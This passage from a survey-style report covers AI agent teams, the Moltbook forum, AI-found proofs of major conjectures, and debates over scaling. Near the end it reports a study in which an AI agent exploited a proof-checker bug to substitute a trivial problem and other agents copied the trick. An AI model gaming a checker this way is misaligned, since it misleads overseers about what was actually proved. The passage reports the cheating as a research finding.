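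Some of the evidence may also come late. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for proposing experiments or setting research strategy, which are probably the last parts of research that AI would take over. They warn that data on these may appear only shortly before full automation. In Burtsev's model, progress looks almost the same just after R passes 1 as it did just before. Researchers would need measurements from several earlier generations of models to notice the change.

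## Do teams of AI agents add up to more than their members?

Predictions of rapid AI-driven research often assume that companies will run thousands or millions of AI researchers at once. In the economists' growth model, the benefit of adding researchers depends on λ, the return to research effort. If duplicated work lowered λ to 0.5, doubling the number of agents would raise the rate of progress by only 41%. Experiments with small teams can't measure λ for AI research, but they show when extra agents help and when they hinder one another.

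Some researchers go further and claim that a group of agents could be superintelligent even if none of its members were.

### How a team works

In a common design, a lead agent splits a task, gives the parts to worker agents and combines what they produce. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) built a simple version for *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*. The lead has an extra tool that starts a worker on a subtask the lead describes. The worker starts a new conversation containing only that subtask, but it shares the team's files. When it finishes, the scaffold adds its report to the lead's conversation. The lead can then send the worker back to do more, merge several workers' code, or start another worker to test the result.

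The lead agent can wait for each worker to finish or keep working in the meantime. Working in the meantime saves time, but leads given few instructions often acted on partial results or ended the task before their workers had finished. Their teams scored about six points lower than teams whose leads waited.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compare four ways to organise a team:

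| Arrangement | Who communicates | How the team reaches a result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nobody | A program joins the agents' outputs without comparing them |
| Centralised | Each worker with the lead | The lead directs, checks and combines the work |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | The agents debate in rounds until they agree |
| Hybrid | Workers with the lead and sometimes with one another | The lead decides, after some discussion among workers |

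A much larger group might work as a market instead. Genewein and colleagues draw on research by Tomašev and co-authors on "virtual agent economies", where auctions and prices would steer agents to the tasks others valued most. But buyers would need to know what each seller could do and whether it had done the job. Without this information, Ding and Wang argue, an agent economy would become a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones.

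A large group could also keep a central lead. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every worker directly.

### Why a group might surpass its members

A group can gain from parallel work or from specialisation. Ten agents can search an archive faster than one by each taking a tenth of it, but one agent could do the same search given ten times as long. With specialisation, members get better at their own part of the work, so the group achieves more with the same total effort. Genewein and colleagues note that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food.

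If a group used the effort it saved to add members, each member could specialise further. A group might also overcome the limits of its individual members, such as how much text a model can take in at once.

This argument is about future systems. Genewein and colleagues write that in present teams "specialization is often superficial", because the members are usually one general model with different instructions. A copy told to act as a security expert has the same parameters as a copy told to write documentation. The instructions may direct its attention usefully, but they don't give it years of experience in security. Most of the efficiency that present teams gain therefore comes from working in parallel.

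### What a team loses by passing messages

Splitting a task also has a cost. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, describe it mathematically. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C everything a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that team members write from that material. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality holds because a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. A single agent that made perfect use of C would therefore do at least as well as an agent given only M.

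Real models don't make perfect use of long texts, so a team could still do better than a single agent by breaking the material into manageable pieces. The inequality also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside C, so it doesn't apply to a team whose members find new information with tools.

Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require linking several facts. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on reasoning tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% across four models and two benchmarks, while the best kind of team, in which agents debated, averaged 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the gap had almost closed. The single agent did worse than most of the teams only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

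The researchers then replaced some of the text's tokens with random ones. The single agent remained ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens, but a team that worked through the problem in steps did better when they replaced 70%. Teams may therefore be most useful when the relevant information is hard to pick out.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Kim and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with nine models from three companies on six benchmarks. They gave every system the same tools and instructions, and allowed teams and single agents the same total number of steps.

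| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | About 55% (independent) |
| Finding information on websites | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | About 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | About 56% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
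| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

In the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. A single agent had to do these one after another and didn't get far enough with any of them. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences in which each step depended on the last. A single agent made a stone wall in three actions by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which everyone could already see, and used up its steps on messages about the job.

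Averaged over all the benchmarks and arrangements, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. This suggests that teams will help less on any given task as models improve, though they may still be useful on the harder tasks that better models take on. The result is a rough guide because the statistical model behind it explains about 37% of the variation in unseen cases, and the two software benchmarks used only 20 tasks each.

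Teams of agents can fail in ways that a single agent can't, which helps explain why adding agents can make results worse. Cemri and colleagues (2025), whose classification Kim and colleagues use, identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: badly specified tasks or roles, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results. The Minecraft team had the first problem, because its work was badly divided from the start. A lead agent that ends a task before its workers report is an example of the second. Single agents can also check their work poorly, but misunderstandings between agents happen only in teams.

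### One agent or several on a whole program

Software is a good test for teams because a large program has many parts that have to work together. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, asked agents to build whole programs from scratch. The NL2Repo benchmark gives the agents a written description of a program, and ProgramBench also lets them run the original program and compare its output with their own. The agents never see the tests used to score them.

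The researchers drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark. They ran OpenAI's models alone and then with permission to start up to 20 helpers, all copies of the same model:

| Model and benchmark | Tests passed by one agent | Tests passed by a team | Cost of the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2× |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1× |
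| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6× |

When Lyu and colleagues compared scores at equal cost, the single agent matched or beat the team. Even the gains in the table are uncertain. Two runs of the same system on the same task differed by about seven points on average, and more than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain came from a single task.

The gains on hard ProgramBench tasks were larger. When Lyu and colleagues looked for the reason, they found that single agents tended to stop as soon as their own checks passed, while many hidden tests still failed. On 16 hard tasks, a team of GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored 8.8 points higher than a single agent and cost 275% more. The researchers then gave a single agent a one-sentence instruction to explore the original program thoroughly before writing its own, which raised its score by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%. On the median task, however, the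 instruction added only 1.3 points, while using a team added 4.9, so most of the instruction's average benefit came from a few tasks.

The team's average gain on these tasks fell to 6.0 points with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which checks more of its work unprompted. On the ten hard tasks in the random sample, however, the median gain rose from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points over the same three models. The trend depends too much on the choice of tasks to show whether better models make teams unnecessary.

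Teams looked better in very long runs. Lyu and colleagues made agents keep working on three hard tasks until a large time budget ran out. At equal cost, the team finished clearly ahead on one task, slightly ahead on another and behind on the third. A lone agent seems to fall behind partly because its conversation grows so long that the agent keeps making small edits to the same code. When the researchers cleared a single agent's conversation every three hours and let it continue from its existing code, it did about as well as a new team that had spent the same amount. The team's helpers had been useful partly because each began with an empty conversation.

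The teams' code was also better organised. On one task, the lone GPT-5.6 Sol agent wrote all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team divided its program among 22 files. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol also divided its code when working alone, typically among 21 files in the long runs.

Samway and colleagues report a more favourable result for teams on ProgramBench, using the same GPT-5.6 Sol model. Their teams did better than single agents but cost three to seven times as much, and the researchers didn't match the budgets. The single agents made only about 20 tool calls per task, compared with 44 to 140 for the teams, so some of the difference may again come from the single agents stopping too soon.

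The study found that the benefit of extra agents depends on what they do. Workers helped most by exploring the original program before anyone wrote code. A strong lead with cheap models as explorers achieved 47.5% of the gain of an all-strong team for 13.9% of the added cost. When the cheap models wrote code instead, the team did worse than the strong agent alone. This division of labour works because exploring is easier than coding, not because the cheap models are especially good at it.

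Adding workers eventually stops helping. In the same study, adding coders or testers beyond four brought little benefit, partly because more coders split the program into more files for the lead to fit together. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight members, and more per agent when teams were larger.

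At least one team of coding agents has slightly outperformed a single agent even when both had about the same computing time. *CodeTeam* (2026) reports that the team passed 48.25% of tests and the single agent passed 45.80%. Neither completed a whole task in 520 attempts.

### A compiler and a translation

Large demonstrations give a different impression from these experiments. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux operating system.

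The team had no leader. Each agent claimed a task by writing a file to a shared folder, worked on its own copy of the code, merged its changes with the other agents' and then deleted the claim file. If two agents claimed the same task, the software made one of them choose a different one.

The agents wrote all of the compiler, while Carlini spent most of his effort on their working environment, including finding test suites, writing programs to check results and adding tests after noticing mistakes. While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. When the agents tried to compile Linux, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

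Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If Linux then failed, the fault had to involve those files, so each agent could look for bugs in different files. The agents could work in parallel again because a person had found a way to divide the problem.

The compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but the code it produced ran more slowly than GCC's did with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. It also needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones.

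A later project produced software that people now use. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a set of tools for JavaScript programmers, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, four groups of 16 agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, and two AI reviewers checked each change for faults. At first none of the translated code compiled, and the agents had to fix the errors.

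The old program showed exactly what the new one had to do. Willison (2026) notes that Bun also had tests containing a million checks, which worked whatever language the program was written in. Anthropic says that the new version passed all the existing tests before it replaced the old one, and that the 19 faults that appeared afterwards have been fixed. The rewrite would have cost about $165,000 at ordinary prices.

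Neither project tested a single agent with the same budget, so they can't show that the teams were more capable than their members. They do show a large gain in speed. One agent running the compiler's sessions one after another at the same pace would have needed about 32 weeks instead of two. Speed matters for superintelligence because the strict definition requires a system to finish well before its human rivals. But both teams were building something whose correct behaviour people already knew. In a review of the Claude compiler, summarised by Willison, the compiler designer Chris Lattner concluded that automating this kind of work makes design and judgement more important.

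### Moltbook

Moltbook, an online forum only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. Many people thought they were watching a society of agents emerge by itself, and Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

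Much of the activity on Moltbook came from people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. A flaw in the site also let people post as any agent.

Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents were acting independently. The software behind most of them wakes an agent at regular intervals, whereas a person may prompt it at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each agent's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which suggests independence, 54.8% scored above 1, which suggests human prompting, and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral episodes Li traced began with a clearly independent agent.

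Timing is imperfect evidence of human involvement, because an agent might post irregularly for technical reasons, and Li found no link between timing and the content of posts. But after a 44-hour shutdown, owners had to reconnect their agents, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. One would expect this if people were closely involved with those accounts.

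Even without human prompting, the agents formed little that resembled a working society. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.3 million posts over 40 days and found that 91.4% of authors never returned to discussions they had started. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human networks. The agents regularly downloaded and followed a checklist from the site, but they ignored advice to upvote good posts until it became a step on that list.

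Some researchers saw more social behaviour. *MoltNet* (2026) found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and objected when others broke a community's conventions. The network as a whole also resembled human networks in shape, but *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) points out that such shapes can arise in many kinds of network. The agents had no common problem to solve, so Moltbook offers no evidence that a group could think better than its members.

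### What a genuine collective gain would look like

For a team and a single agent with the same budget, B, the fair comparison test comes down to one quantity:

G(B) = team's score with B − best single-agent score with B

The single agent should be free to work in one long session, restart with an empty conversation, or make several attempts and choose the best. It should also get the same advice as the team about checking its work. Otherwise, a positive G may only mean that the single agent stopped early or got lost in a long conversation.

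The financial tasks come closest to passing, with a gain of 28 points for the same number of steps. However, Kim and colleagues used models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the tasks divided naturally into separate inquiries. Evidence for the collective pathway would have to come from problems that nobody had divided in advance, where the agents had to find a good division themselves and change it when it stopped working. G should also grow with the budget and the size of the team, but so far the benefits of adding coders have levelled off at about four.

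A separate experiment could test whether team members specialise. After a team had worked together for several months, researchers could swap the members' roles but let each keep what it had learned. The team should do noticeably worse if its members had become real specialists, whereas new instructions would be enough to restore its performance if they were still interchangeable copies.

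## Do AI proofs of famous conjectures show new ideas?

A superintelligence would need ideas that people have not had. AI has its best claim to such ideas in mathematics. In autumn 2026, AI systems solved several problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and computers could check many of the proofs.

People named AI proofs of famous conjectures as a warning sign long before any appeared. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI began solving major mathematical problems. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), says that people named the Riemann hypothesis in advance more often than any other problem. This matters because a company that tries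 hundreds of problems and publishes its successes may only have found the ones that suit AI, whereas nobody chose the Riemann hypothesis after the fact.

The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

### Proofs that a computer can check

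Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write a proof as code, down to the smallest logical step. A small program called the kernel then checks each step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow from Lean's axioms and earlier results.

A proof can pass this check and still prove the wrong theorem if the code doesn't state the intended one. The kernel could also have bugs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers dealt with both problems by comparing the theorem in the code with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and by running the proof through several independently written checkers.

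A Lean proof isn't in itself evidence of a new idea. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Claude took 11 days in September 2026 to translate the known 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean. The translation was a huge feat, but the ideas in the proof came from people.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives a simple version. Suppose each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln(x), where ln is the natural logarithm. We could then predict how many primes there are up to any number n, and the hypothesis says that the actual count never differs from this prediction by much more than √n. Up to a million, for example, the prediction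 is about 78,627 primes and the actual count is 78,498, a difference of 129, while √n is 1,000.

In August 2026, a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed but made progress on a related problem, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about the points where a certain function equals zero. Claude raised the minimum share of these points known to satisfy the statement from 41.6% to 67.2%.

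On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof found with Claude. According to Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge had been combining two quite different ideas in a simplified "toy setting" and guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. From there, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

The proof is based on an argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar hypothesis in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at one point. For example, x² is zero twice at x = 0. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Ideas from the toy setting led Alpöge and Claude to imitate it with a chain of theta lifts, an existing way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested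 using about √X lifts to study the primes up to X, or about 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million.

The work took about six weeks, and Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. AI-generated mathematics from OpenAI therefore helped another company's system, Claude, reach a larger result. It is hard to say how much Alpöge's guidance mattered, because Claude had neither that guidance nor OpenAI's new results when it failed in August, and had both by November.

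The original proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis ran to 17 million lines. Five days later, other Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that both versions passed every check. His working guide for human readers has reached 265 pages and still relies on 13 statements that it does not prove. Williams writes that it is too early to say whether the proof contains ideas that will help in other areas.

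### The Unique Games Conjecture

The Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by the computer scientist Subhash Khot, is about puzzles with many unknowns, each with a fixed set of possible values. Each rule links two unknowns, so that choosing a value for one leaves exactly one permitted value for the other. If some choice of values satisfies every rule, a solver can find it easily by trying each value for one unknown and working out the rest from the rules.

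The conjecture is that this changes when the rules can't quite all hold at once. Some puzzles have a choice of values that satisfies 99% of the rules, while in others no choice satisfies more than 1%. If the conjecture is true, telling the two apart is NP-hard when there are enough possible values, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast method.

This has consequences for many practical problems. One is Max Cut, where the goal is to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The standard method always gets at least about 87.8% of the maximum number of links, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

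OpenAI released an AI proof on 6 October, along with hundreds of other results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years and is married to Aaronson. Proofs of this kind usually depend on a code, which writes each value as a long string so that testing a few positions will catch mistakes. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by a recursive construction. This code differs from the "long code" and the "short code" that specialists already knew.

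Moshkovitz is well placed to recognise a new construction, but these were text messages sent on the night of the release, before anyone had properly understood the proof. Moshkovitz also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and thought another proof might use a more natural, existing code, in which case the system invented something the problem did not require.

People had posed the conjecture and spent years on partial results, which the proof cites. An advisory group that included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten recommended the release. It is less clear how much OpenAI's staff guided the search. Human experts were still making progress too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own after hearing rumours in September of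 the AI proof.

### Minimum spanning trees

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight, where a link's weight might be the length of cable between two towns. Computer scientists had searched for decades for a deterministic linear-time algorithm, one that finds the tree without random choices and in time proportional to the size of the network. They already had a linear-time algorithm that used random choices. The best deterministic algorithm was slower by a factor that grows with the network, but so slowly that it would stay below five for any network that could exist. The gap therefore had little practical importance, though it was of great theoretical interest.

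On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that closes it. They write that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. They then checked, simplified and clarified the argument.

This is unusually good evidence about who did what, because researchers build careers on their ideas and have little reason to give away the credit. Unlike in the other two cases, people understood the argument well enough to improve it before they published it.

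### The abstraction barrier

The "abstraction barrier" is a hypothesis that AI systems trained mainly on human writing can't get beyond human concepts. Genewein and colleagues credit it to their co-author Alexander Lerchner, whose paper *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) argues that computation can simulate consciousness but not produce it.

The argument is that a model can combine concepts faster than any person and remember more of them, but cannot form new ones from raw experience. People arrived at the concept of force by noticing patterns in the physical world, proposing ideas about them and testing those ideas over a long time. A model learns the concept only after someone has put it into words. Genewein and colleagues ask what would happen if developers trained a modern model on as much text as they use today, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They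 think it highly improbable that the model would reach general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to build on.

The autumn proofs differ in how far they go beyond existing work. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need. Aaronson describes both proofs as a difficult shortening step followed by diagonalisation, "the oldest trick in the book", which means constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Both therefore seem to recombine existing ideas. The Riemann proof joins Stepanov's method to theta lifts, which seems to be the kind of new connection Tao had in mind. The code in the Unique Games proof goes furthest beyond existing work, if Moshkovitz's first impression is right.

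That code is strong evidence that models can do more than rearrange constructions people have already made. It is weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier, because mathematicians can define the code using the human concepts of strings, probabilities and tests.

But this defence of the barrier also implies that human mathematicians have seldom had a new idea, because they define every new concept in terms of older ones. A fairer standard is whether other people later use a concept for problems it was not designed to solve, as they did with calculus. An earlier AI proof may meet that standard. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Liam Price, who has no advanced training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to prove a conjecture by a method no human had thought of. Experts believe the method may have further uses. The autumn results are too recent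 to judge this way.

The barrier might hold in physics but not in mathematics, where a model can try out a new definition, check whether the proof works, and change the definition if it doesn't. In physics, only observations and experiments can show whether a new concept describes the world. Genewein and colleagues mention several AI proofs from autumn 2026 and still treat the barrier as an open question, though they suggest that large groups of systems might get round it.

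### A model that stops in 1911

Demis Hassabis has proposed testing whether an AI system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

Deriving general relativity from what was known in 1911 is much easier than starting before Newton. A model with knowledge up to 1911 would have calculus, electromagnetism, special relativity and the geometry of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 1850s. It would also have Einstein's observation that a person in free fall feels no weight. It could check a new theory against the known shift in Mercury's orbit, which is about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. The difficult part would be to combine these ideas and recognize that gravity is the curvature of space and time.

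In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that present models lack what this step requires. The paper distinguishes between induction (finding patterns in data), deduction (drawing out the consequences of assumptions) and abduction (coming up with a new explanation). Zahavy thinks that AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction but has no mechanism for abduction. General relativity is a good example of abduction because Einstein had too little data to reach it just by finding patterns. The paper appeared in January, before the autumn proofs, but they don't refute it. Finding a proof can take inspired guesses, but for each of the famous conjectures, someone had already guessed the conclusion.

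The test would be hard to run fairly. A single later physics text misdated to before 1911 could give away the answer. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use today, so the model might fail only because it had too little to learn from. A prompt that asks the model to reconcile gravity with special relativity would also give it a step that Einstein took himself, since he decided on his own that the two needed reconciling.

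Holding back some smaller discoveries from before 1911 as well would make a failure more informative. If the model could not find those either, its failure on general relativity would be little evidence that it struggles with great leaps in particular. Epoch AI's InnovationEval similarly held back a recent discovery in machine learning, and neither model succeeded.

### Fields without a proof checker

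Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI". Williams, by contrast, raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, in which case models might solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

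Both could be right, because reliable checking makes a very large difference. Suppose a system finds a correct answer once in 1,000 attempts. In mathematics, it can keep trying until a proof checker confirms that it has succeeded. Now suppose the system is just as good at explaining why an economy went into recession, but the judge who recognises a correct explanation also accepts 1% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, the judge will accept about ten wrong explanations and one right one, so someone who relies on the judge will be wrong about ten times out of 11.

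Training also depends on reliable checks. A developer can reward a model for each proof that passes the checker and be confident that it is learning to prove theorems. With a less reliable judge, the model also learns whatever persuades the judge. Some checks are reliable but slow. A drug trial can take years, and a chemical reaction takes the same time however fast the model is.

Even in mathematics, a flawed checker can make an AI seem to have proved something it hasn't. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and then staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

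AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and economics in how easily its results can be checked, since it is easy to test whether code is faster but hard to test whether a training method is better. Some mathematical results could speed up AI more directly. According to Aaronson, the results that OpenAI released in October include a way to multiply two n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, compared with about n^2.37 for the best earlier methods. For n = 10,000, the new exponent would cut the number of steps to about a third if everything else were equal, but it seldom is. The exponent leaves out constant factors, which have made earlier record-holding methods too slow for real computers. The result would speed up AI only if someone turned it into practical code.

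Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that a mathematician compared OpenAI's September announcement of its proof about the equations of fluid flow to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. The comparison understates how general the new systems are, since the models that prove theorems also write software, read charts and control robots.

A general system can still be superhuman in only one field. GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas for the spanning-tree algorithm, but in the same month, models including Astra reused existing ideas in Epoch's research tasks, Epoch found. A superintelligence would have to excel in virtually every domain, and many domains have no equivalent of Lean. An AI-generated biological theory that correctly predicted the results of new experiments would be better evidence of general ability than another proof, especially if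 an AI system had also chosen the question.

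## Can the present kind of model go all the way, or are parts missing?

A model that finds a proof doesn't get better at mathematics as a result, because its parameters stay fixed until its developer trains it again. Some researchers expect limitations like this to disappear, or to stop mattering, as developers put more computing power, data and trial-and-error training into the present kind of model. Others think superintelligence needs parts that such models lack at any scale.

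### Scale and its critics

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues for scaling from the company's history. Around 2017, OpenAI noticed that several of its projects, including ones in robotics and language, kept improving as it gave them more computing power. It then sought much more computing power and concentrated on a few methods that could use it. Pachocki regards the algorithms researchers have invented since largely as discoveries made in the course of scaling, and expects that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

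Pachocki doesn't claim that models will acquire every human ability. To be very useful or very dangerous, they need only surpass people in enough of them, which is less than the strict definition of superintelligence requires. Other optimists also claim less than that definition requires. The start-up Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) says that pretraining, reinforcement learning for agents and long context are enough to automate AI research. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, makes a similar claim about AGI in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. Getting from there to superintelligence would still require automated research or further scaling.

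Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known critic. In March 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told a conference that language models no longer interested him much. He named four problems he found more interesting: understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. He left Meta later that year to start a company that would work on them.

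In one of his arguments, LeCun compares a model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much data as a leading model reads in training. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that much text, yet the child understands everyday physics better than the model does. But most of what a child sees is repetitive, and people born blind also learn to reason well, so the comparison is less decisive than it looks. Still, it shows that children learn from far fewer words than models do.

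LeCun has also argued that models which write one token at a time must eventually go wrong, because each token adds another chance of error. But agents now notice and fix many of their mistakes, and the growth in their time horizons from 30 seconds to at least 12 hours is strong evidence against his argument.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, accepts scaling but objects to what developers are scaling. Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, and supporters of scaling often cite it. But in September 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models were a dead end because they imitate what people have written. Animals, by contrast, learn throughout their lives by trying things and adjusting to the results. Developers have partly addressed this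 objection by training models on tasks through trial and error, but the developers choose the tasks, and the learning stops when they release the model.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, and that models generalise far worse than people. If the abstraction barrier exists, it would be another weakness that scaling can't fix.

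### What developers are scaling

Developers can use more computing power in pretraining, in reinforcement learning or while the model works on an answer. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining, that later training lets the model access this knowledge, and that the scaffold lets the model apply it.

Pretraining has the most predictable returns. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, falls with computing power C roughly as C^(−0.05). Ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Later researchers found more efficient training methods, but the returns still diminish.

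Reinforcement learning can teach a model things that nobody wrote down, such as which way of searching a large program tends to find the bug. But it yields less information per unit of computing power than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, while an agent in reinforcement learning may write 10,000 tokens and receive a single score. Pachocki acknowledges that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. In an April interview, *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), he discussed one proposed remedy, which is to extend reinforcement learning beyond easily checked work to longer tasks.

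More test-time compute lets a model reason for longer or make more attempts. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts will be correct 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), and a checker that recognises the right answer can select it. Without a checker, choosing among the five answers is guesswork.

Computing power for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, according to Epoch AI figures that Genewein and colleagues cite. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from threefold to sixfold a year. Combined with the growth in computing power, the lower estimate gives roughly tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, and the higher gives more than twentyfold. Running a fixed AI workload also gets at least four times cheaper each year by their conservative estimate, so a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about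 $16 or less in three years.

AI models have improved faster since reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. Some of that acceleration may be a one-off. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training budget can't repeat that fiftyfold increase. After that, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the whole budget.

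### The shortage of human text

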